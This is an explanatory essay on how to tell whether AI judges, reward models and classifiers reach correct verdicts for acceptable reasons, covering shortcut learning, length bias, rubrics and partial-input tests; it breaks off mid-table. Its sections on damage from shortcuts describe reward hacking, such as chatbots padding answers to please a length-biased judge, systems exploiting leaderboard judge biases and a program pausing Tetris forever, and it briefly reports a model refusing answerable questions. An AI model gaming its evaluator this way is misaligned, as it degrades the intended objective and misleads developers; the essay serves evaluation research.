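# Detecting when an AI reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons

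## Why agreement with humans does not show how a verdict was reached

An AI system that classifies, scores or compares things can give the same answers people would but base them on something people would reject, such as the length of a text or a label claiming that an expert wrote it. Developers usually check these systems by measuring agreement, the share of cases in which the system's answer matches a human's. Agreement doesn't show what produced the answers, so finding that out requires other methods.

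### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, owned and exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about sums and dates by tapping a hoof, including when strangers asked them and von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, reported that it had found no tricks.

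Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes the tests that settled the matter. In the autumn of 1904, Oskar Pfungst, working with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, asked the horse the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the totals.

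In tests with large blinders, Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not, which showed that the help came through his eyes. Pfungst then found the signal. After asking for a number, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected answer, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. To check this, Pfungst gave the signal on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

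Changing whether the questioner knew the answer, while keeping the problem the same, showed that Hans could not add. If he had been able to add, the questioner's knowledge would have made no difference. Counting his correct answers could not have revealed this, since he was nearly always right under ordinary conditions. Looking for fraud did not help either, because the questioners cued him with movements they did not intend to make.

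### What "reason" can mean

A verdict is the decision an AI gives: a class label, a score, a preference between two answers, or a pass or flag. The "reason" for a verdict can mean at least two things, which philosophers have long distinguished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons someone acts on. In its example, a Chancellor taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax would be no worse, but her reason for introducing it would not count in its favour.

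For AI verdicts, the counterpart of a normative reason is an *acceptable reason*, a property of the input that humans would accept as grounds for the verdict. Who decides what is acceptable, and how, is a separate hard question. The counterpart of a motivating reason is an *operative reason*, a property of the input that changes the verdict when someone changes that property alone. An experiment like Pfungst's can test for operative reasons without settling whether a machine acts for reasons in the full sense. A single verdict can have several operative reasons, some acceptable and some not.

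Then there is the *stated reason*, or rationale, which is whatever the AI writes to explain its verdict. It may or may not match the operative reason. So stated and operative reasons can each be good or bad, independently of each other. Take a teacher who gives a top mark to an essay that deserves one:

| | Good operative reason | Bad operative reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Good stated reason** | The argument won the teacher over, and the comment praises the argument. | The teacher recognised a favourite pupil's handwriting, and the comment praises the argument. |
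| **Bad stated reason** | The argument won the teacher over, but the hurried comment praises only the neat layout. | The teacher marks by neatness, and the comment praises the neat layout. |

The mark is right in all four cells, so a second examiner who compared marks would find perfect agreement, and an agreement score cannot tell the cells apart. Reading the comments lets the examiner distinguish the top row from the bottom, but not the left column from the right. The comments are also misleading in two cells, because the one at the top right gives false reassurance and the one at the bottom left casts doubt on sound marking. To tell the columns apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by giving the teacher the same essay typed and without a name.

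### Judges, reward models and chains of thought

Much of this work now concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM that a developer has prompted to evaluate another model's output against set criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that they are cheaper and faster than human graders. It also cites the early result that gave them credibility, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time.

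A reward model also scores answers, but developers use its scores to train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect human choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then adjust a chatbot so that its answers score higher. A standard reward model returns only a number. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *R-Align* that such a model may rely on features that merely accompany good answers in the preference data, such as length and formatting. A generative reward model writes a rationale before giving its verdict.

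Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model generates this text just as it generates the answer, so the text can look like a record of how the model reached the answer without being one. Whether it matches the actual reason has to be tested.

Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply offers sympathy and a few tips in bullet points, while the other lectures on the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but its rationale is that bullet points are easier to scan. They call this spurious correctness, meaning a right verdict with a rationale that fails a check against reference reasons. This case belongs in the bottom row of the teacher's table, but the rationale alone doesn't show which column it belongs in. To find out, someone would have to remove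 the bullet points, keep the sympathy, and ask the model again.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, attributes right judgments with wrong reasons to developers training and evaluating judges and generative reward models on correct outcomes without checking the reasoning. The Qwen researchers call the result "deceptive alignment", a phrase that elsewhere in AI safety usually means a model behaving well in training as a strategy. A judge needs no such strategy to reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, just as Hans didn't need to intend to fool anyone.

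### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each with a question, two answers, and a human verdict on which answer is better. Humans preferred the longer answer in 850 of them and the shorter one in the other 150. A judge that always picks the longer answer will agree with the humans 85% of the time. A second judge, which assesses quality, also agrees with them 85% of the time, whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one.

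| | Better answer is longer (850) | Better answer is shorter (150) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Judge that reads for quality | about 85% | about 85% | about 85% |

The totals are the same. The judges are not even close to interchangeable: if the second judge's errors fall evenly, the two give different verdicts on about 255 of the 1,000 items. Everything that tells them apart in the last column has averaged out, and the evidence sits in the 150 comparisons where length and quality part. A developer who did not think of length would have no cause to look at those items separately. If the test set had contained none of them, there would be nothing to look at. (Contrast sets, which come later, are a way of writing such items on purpose.)

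Better statistics on the same verdicts do not rescue the test. A common refinement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

With the answers in random order, chance agreement is 0.5, and both judges get κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the first judge agrees with humans because it follows a rule that predicts their verdicts on this data.

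Kappa is still useful for other purposes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges, including models from spring 2026, on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons. Raw agreement with humans ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. (Some of that gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.) They also checked whether judges gave the same verdicts when retested. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but were strongly biased towards answers in one position. For Qwen, the favoured position won about 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. Consistency doesn't show that a judge's reasons are sound, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

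Length is a stand-in in this example and is not meant to describe current judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges they tested, at least under the one set of instructions they used. Older data come closer to the example. The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test for chatbots, compares judges with human majorities on about 650 instructions. A rule that always chose the longest answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human and 69.2% for the best judge built on GPT-4. The developers suspected that the human annotators were biased towards length. If they were, measuring agreement with them partly rewards a judge for sharing that bias.

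It is not always clear whether a preference for longer answers is a bias. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare AI-written legal work of deliberately different quality, and the better work was usually longer. They then regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. If extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. Yang and colleagues decline to call all of this bias, since thorough legal analysis may take more words. That seems right to me for legal work, but it means length can be a shortcut in one task and a fair sign of substance in another. Length looks like a less reliable sign in medicine. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were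 systematically longer even where they were no better on safety.

### Shortcut learning

The judge that picks the longer answer is a case of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call shortcut learning. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to sort the pictures by the position of the shapes rather than by what they looked like.

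Geirhos and colleagues locate this failure by sorting decision rules into ever narrower sets. Most conceivable rules do not fit the training data. Some that fit amount to memorising it and fail on new examples. Others work on new examples, but only if those come from the same source as the training data, and these are the shortcuts. The intended rule also works when conditions change. The usual test in machine learning does not separate shortcuts from the intended rule, because it holds out a random part of the data, which shares every accidental regularity with the rest. In the toy problem, at least three rules pass such a test: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. The data give the network no reason to prefer the rule humans had in mind.

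More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it contains the same regularity. The usual training objective doesn't help either, because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend that, by default, developers not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. In the worked example, this rule would stop a developer from concluding that a judge scoring 85% assesses quality, but it would not show that the judge relies on length.

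Their definition identifies a shortcut by its failure when conditions change. A slightly wider definition is more useful for judging verdicts. It counts as a shortcut any operative reason that predicts the right verdict on familiar data but that humans would not accept as grounds for it. A judge that favours any answer labelled as an expert's is using a shortcut, even if the labels have always been accurate so far.

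### Two ways a shortcut does damage

The correlation between a shortcut and the right answer can break when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. This gave reasonably good predictions with little knowledge of pneumonia. Similarly, in the worked example, the accuracy of the judge that picks the longer answer equals the share of comparisons in which the longer answer is better. On a task where that share is 55%, it scores 55%, while the judge that reads for quality can still score 85%.

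The other kind of damage comes from training and needs no change in the outside world. If the developer uses the length judge to train a chatbot, every added paragraph raises the score, so the chatbot learns to add paragraphs whether or not they are useful. The 850-to-150 split was measured on answers written before this training, so it is weak evidence about the new ones. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Geirhos and colleagues give an older example, a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

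An automatic judge can do harm even when it errs no more often than people do. AlpacaEval at first did not control for response length because human annotators had a length bias similar to the judge's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that after the test became a public leaderboard, AI systems proved able to exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. Lai and colleagues saw a model's quality collapse when it was trained with a reward model that gave poor rationales. Another reward model with about as good an agreement score caused no such collapse.

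## Deciding in advance which reasons are acceptable

Suppose a developer pads an answer with 200 extra words and an LLM judge changes its verdict. The experiment shows that length influenced the verdict. Whether that was a mistake depends on the task. Length was a proper reason if the user had asked for at most 300 words and the padding broke that limit, but not if the user set no limit and the padding added nothing. The experimental result is the same in both cases, so the developer also needs a standard for which reasons are acceptable for this task.

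The developer should write down which reasons are acceptable before running the test, because people can defend almost any property once they know it affected a verdict. Longer answers may be more thorough, for example, and confident ones may come from better-informed writers. Yang and colleagues faced this difficulty with their lawyers' preference for longer documents, which they could measure but declined to call a bias.

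A standard can take at least four forms. The table applies each to the earlier example of a user who froze during a presentation and received two replies.

| Form | A possible entry | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | The number of bullet points must not change the verdict. | Little, once someone has thought of the feature | Shortcuts nobody listed, and features that are proper only in context |
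| Checklist of experts' reasons | Experts preferred this reply because it acknowledges the user's embarrassment. | Experts' explanations for every item | Good reasons that no expert happened to give |
| Rubric of considerations | +3 for considering the user's distress, −2 for blaming the user | Experts' time to write and weight criteria for every case | Whether a consideration that appears in the reasoning affected the verdict |
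| Critical questions | Would this advice still help if the user had to present again tomorrow? | Several rounds of questions and scoring for every verdict | Whether the argument the model defends is the one that produced the verdict |

### Forbidden features and the meaning of "spurious"

One entry in a list of forbidden features can apply to every example in a data set, and a tester can check whether a model relies on that feature by editing inputs. Deciding which features belong on the list is the hard part. Researchers usually say that a forbidden feature has a spurious correlation with the right verdict, but they disagree about what makes a correlation spurious.

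Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a very strict rule for tasks meant to test language understanding: no single word should carry any information about the label. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the presence of a word and *y* is the label, then *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>) should be the same for every label, so 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem and treat any departure from it as an artefact. The rule applies even to "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows it also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

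Their model of how artefacts arise is simple. Someone draws examples from a balanced source and, whenever the word appears with a negative label, throws the example away with probability *r*. All the positive examples containing the word survive, along with a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones. Among the surviving examples that contain the word, the share with a positive label is therefore

*p*(positive | word) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − *r*)/2) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

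With *r* = 0.2 this comes to about 0.556 instead of 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the figure where it is and only makes the departure easier to detect. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected without bias, and *n* is the number of times the word occurs. At a share of 0.556, 100 occurrences give a *z* of about 1.1, which could easily be chance, while 10,000 give about 11.

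Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Even after a severe correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number were associated with one of these three labels, including bland words such as "for" and "to". The researchers then gave a trained model single words instead of sentence pairs. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, for words strongly associated with that label than for words weakly associated with it.

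Three replies appeared in 2022. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing", written by reviewers who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise, and Gardner's rule treats both correlations the same way. But replacing "amazing" with "greasy" should change the verdict, and replacing "pizza" with "movie" should not. The rule can also pass data in which single words matter a lot. If reviewers used "is" and "isn't" equally often in praise and complaint, neither the verb nor the adjective after it would predict the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one would reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. Someone has to say, for instance, that actors' names should make no difference to the sentiment of a film review.

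Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show why a flat list of features goes wrong. They describe each feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs both the word and the rest of the sentence to choose the label. A model therefore needs to use "not", but it is taking a shortcut if it answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

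These features also need different tests. A tester can check for reliance on a director's name by swapping the name and seeing whether the verdict changes. Testing for over-reliance on "not" requires examples that share the word but have different correct labels, and writing those examples changes other things too. For example, Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs that shared most or all of their words, although the first sentence did not imply the second. The model got 56% right on one set and 94% on the other. Both sets targeted the same shortcut, but one also required grammar that was rare in the training data.

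Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against balancing data until no word predicts a label. If the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs, then triples, and so on up to whole texts would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that some correlations count as knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so it is reasonable for a reader who knows nothing else about the situation to assume that they are.

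Gardner's rule still makes sense for building data that test whether a model can combine words. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. The replies are more useful for auditing a judge. They suggest that each entry should state how a change should affect the verdict, instead of just naming a feature. "Length" would become something like "padding must not raise the score, and breaking a stated word limit must lower it".

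### Experts' reasons and how much each should count

After ruling out bad reasons, a developer still has to identify good ones. One way is to ask experts to explain their verdicts and turn the explanations into a checklist, as in the HelpSteer3-Atomic checklists discussed later. But people who agree on a verdict can disagree about the reasons for it.

Researchers object to spurious correlations for different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the grounds each gave, which could be more than one. About 44% of the papers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data, 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful, and 18% that a human would not use it. Only 4% relied on the usual statistical definition, that the correlation is not causal. All four common objections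 apply to the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token in the scan. A grader using a checklist built from one critic's explanation would mark the other three objections as wrong, so whoever writes the checklist has to decide whether any accepted reason is enough or whether a rationale must give them all.

People can also agree about the qualities of two answers and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 21 LLM judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, separately, the one with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. The analysis excluded two judges that strongly favoured answers in one position. Pairs of the remaining judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they preferred the same answer and 85.9% when they preferred different ones. In one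 case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All of them found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the other more insightful.

Agreement was lower than that average on some important attributes. When judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. In a small human study, seven people also agreed more on attributes than on overall verdicts. They agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of verdicts, across 21 cases chosen because models disagreed about them.

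To estimate how much each attribute counted, the researchers fitted a model to each judge's choices:

Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(*b* + **w** · **d**).

Here **d** lists how the two answers compare on each attribute, **w** holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights summarise patterns in the judges' choices but do not establish which reasons determined them, since nobody changed one attribute while holding the others fixed.

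Still, the result shows that listing acceptable reasons is not enough. Empathy and correctness are both fair grounds for preferring one reply to a nervous presenter over another. But a judge that let empathy outweigh correctness in a question about drug doses would judge badly, even though it used only acceptable reasons. So the standard needs to include priorities, at least for the conflicts that matter most.

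Those priorities can be learned from existing labels, but the labels may contain shortcuts of their own. Cao and colleagues used this method and raised the judges' average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. However, the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of their data sets and less wordy in another. Weights fitted to the first set would reward wordiness whether or not anyone had decided that it was a good reason to prefer an answer.

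### Rubrics for cases with several defensible answers

A moral dilemma may have no agreed verdict for experts to explain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets standards for the reasoning and leaves the conclusion open. It has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria. The criteria cover which considerations the reasoning identifies, how clearly it proceeds, how it weighs considerations against each other, and whether the advice is helpful and harmless. The writers weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria. A model gets full marks if its reasoning meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

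To check that the rubrics did not favour one side, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test showed no sign of a large bias, though 30 cases were too few to rule out a small one.

The researchers then scored the chains of thought of 14 models from 2025, using provider-written summaries where the originals were hidden. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria on harmlessness but only 47.9% of the criteria on weighing considerations against each other. Length was again a possible shortcut, because a longer chain of thought has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, which the researchers think may be because smaller models write out more of their reasoning. They added a second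 score that corrects for length.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the rubrics caused many of the low marks. The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to describe something most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against that requirement and propose rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some original criteria combined two demands, such as "suitable and humane", so an answer could make the main point and still fail.

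Models also wrote rubrics for the same dilemmas. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human ones. Across 11 models, points found only in the model-written rubrics outnumbered points found only in the human ones by 2.26 to 1. Some of the extra points may be padding, since many concerned framing or general caution, but the result is evidence that even expert rubrics are incomplete.

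The higher scores are harder to interpret. Models proposed and approved the rewrites, and looser criteria are easier to meet. A rubric broad enough to accept every good argument may also accept many mediocre ones. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the small model reasons about these dilemmas nearly as well as the large one, or the criteria had become too easy to distinguish them.

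A rubric's wording can also let bad answers through. In one project, an LLM judge was told to check answers for false claims about a particular subject. One answer discussed a different subject. The judge noted that the answer failed to address the question, but passed it because an answer with no claims about the subject contains no false ones. A researcher noticed this while reviewing thirty cases by hand. The judge's reason was acceptable under the rubric as written, so checking it against the rubric would not have revealed the problem.

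A rule against off-topic answers would fix this case, but not other gaps in the rubric's wording. The developer can instead tell the judge to follow the rubric's purpose, but it may then fail answers the rubric's author meant to pass. If a judge's only errors come from literal readings like this one, the failure rate it reports is too low.

### Critical questions and the facsimile problem

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) lets the model choose its own argument and then tests whether it can defend that argument, instead of setting criteria for each case. The method draws on the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning with standard objections attached. For example, one objection to an argument from expert opinion is that the issue may lie outside the expert's field.

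In the first of four phases, a model gives a verdict on a dilemma, along with its reasoning and a justification. A judge model then identifies the main scheme in each text and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the case. The first model answers them. Finally, two judge models score whether the claims in the answers are believable, relevant, and together enough to support the conclusion. An argument from consequences and an argument from duty can both score well.

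Henselmans and colleagues applied this to nine models and 200 dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at any point. Seven models failed in 1% to 13% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%. Weak defences were mostly poorly supported and almost never irrelevant. They contained more hedging than strong ones but were about as long. Models contradicted themselves outright or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases.

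A model that narrows its claim in response to a good objection may be reasoning well, but the scoring can mark it down for insufficient support. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. Penalties like this could account for part of Claude's failure rate.

Henselmans and colleagues present the method as a response to what *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026) calls the facsimile problem. They say the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Nothing in the design of an LLM guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. A model might advise a doctor to tell a patient the truth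 because it has weighed the patient's interests, or because questions worded that way usually received that advice in its training data. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that try to expose the difference.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude, roughly, that most of these models are not facsimiles on their test set. That conclusion assumes that a facsimile would fail when questioned about the steps of its argument. But a model that can generate a plausible argument can probably also generate plausible answers to standard objections, whatever produced its verdict. In addition, each model whose reasoning the researchers could examine used a different main scheme in its justification than in its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Critical questions set a useful minimum for an acceptable argument, but they do not replace an intervention on the input.

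### Whose rejection counts

People differ in which reasons they accept. Bell and Wang point out that appeals to how "a human" would do a task often rest on psychological research with mostly Western, educated participants, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. The experts behind MoReBench were 74% male and 55% from the United States. A second expert who reviews each rubric can catch one person's oversight, but is less likely to catch an assumption that most of the group shares.

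People also reject correlations on different grounds, and those grounds can conflict. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the tides predict brightness without causing it. Someone who wants reliable predictions can accept the tides as a basis for judging brightness, while someone who wants a causal connection will not. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer*, the winning answers were longer but not safer, so a standard based on preferences would accept length as a reason and one based on safety would reject it.

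A reason isn't unacceptable just because it is unfamiliar. A doctor might dismiss a real sign of disease because medical training doesn't cover it. When a medical classifier relies on such a sign, it seems better to check whether the sign predicts the disease across hospitals and has a plausible link to it than to ask whether a doctor would have used it.

Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define the conditions for testing a model. These parties could also define which reasons are acceptable. Each entry in the standard would record who rejects a property, for which task and why. The developer could then run the test once, and users, experts and the people affected by the verdicts could each count the shortcuts by their own criteria.

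## Testing a classifier with partial inputs and contrast sets

After a developer decides which parts of an input should determine the verdict, the easiest test is to hide those parts and measure how often the system is still right. For example, a person needs both sentences to judge whether one follows from the other, and needs to see a scan to interpret it. If a model stays accurate without the hidden parts, something else in the data predicts the answer, and a high score on the full task is weak evidence that the model does the task as intended.

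### Hiding half of the input

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. To build SNLI, crowd workers read one sentence, the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that had to be false. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67.0% of the test items, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more kinds of text, the classifier scored 53.9% on one test set and 52.3% on another, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

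The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" were signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the original photos showed dogs. Workers who needed a true sentence replaced details with general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Those who needed a sentence that might be true often added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentence longer. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the guidelines, which included an example that turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors.

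Researchers call such traces annotation artefacts. Each item can be correct on its own, so a person who checks items one by one will not notice them. Removing the items that the classifier got right does not fix the data. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates that the answer is one of the other two labels.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by LLMs instead of people. A classifier trained on one LLM's hypotheses also did much better on other LLMs' hypotheses than on human ones, so different LLMs may produce similar clues.

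### Medical questions without the picture

The same test works on models that take both text and images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, gave multiple-choice medical questions from six data sets to 13 configurations of openly available models. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, 53.96% without the image, and still 29.71% with only the answer options.

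Proprietary models show the same pattern. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks of visual understanding. Without any images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On questions it had not been trained on, it beat the proprietary models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

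Some of this success is legitimate. A question that mentions a fever and a productive cough gives a doctor good reason to suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by selecting 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.28% of them right with the picture and 37.71% without it, while guessing would get 20%. Textual clues could explain why it beat chance without the picture, but so could memorization, because many of these questions are online.

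Partial-input scores also depend on how the tester words the prompt. On the same 175 questions, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without that instruction, it scored higher in 23 of one benchmark's 30 subjects and lower in five. A tester who uses only the guessing instruction will therefore tend to underestimate how well a model can do without the image.

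Testers must also choose between training a new model on the reduced inputs and giving them to an existing one. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on the text of some test questions and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, the model learned little from this training, although GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Training picks up regularities in how people built the test, while an existing model also uses its general knowledge and whatever it has memorised.

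Deleting every question that a model can answer without the image can remove many good questions, because models sometimes guess right. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models got right without the image, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a microscopy benchmark. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). The filter also lowers later scores, because it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

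### What a high or low score leaves open

A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model labeled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For instance, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from one in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

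A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and get all of these edited items wrong. RoBERTa, which was given the full input, got about 73% of the 300 SNLI edits right. Its accuracy ranged from 42% on edits that turned a neutral pair into an implication to 90% on edits that turned a contradiction into one. So the model used the premise much of the time, even though its training data was full of artefacts.

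A low score from a partial-input model can also mislead, because some shortcuts only work when both inputs are visible. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that a model could get every label from the code words, but only if it saw both. They also found a natural shortcut of this kind in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the premise's last noun raised accuracy to 74.6%, which means the new model solved about 15% of the items the first had missed. In one of these, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

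### Challenge sets

If a tester already suspects a particular shortcut, a more informative test is a challenge set, a collection of items on which the shortcut and the real task give different answers. The best-known example is HANS. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it to test three rules of thumb that a model might use to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, after training on MultiNLI.

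| Rule of thumb | Example where it fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
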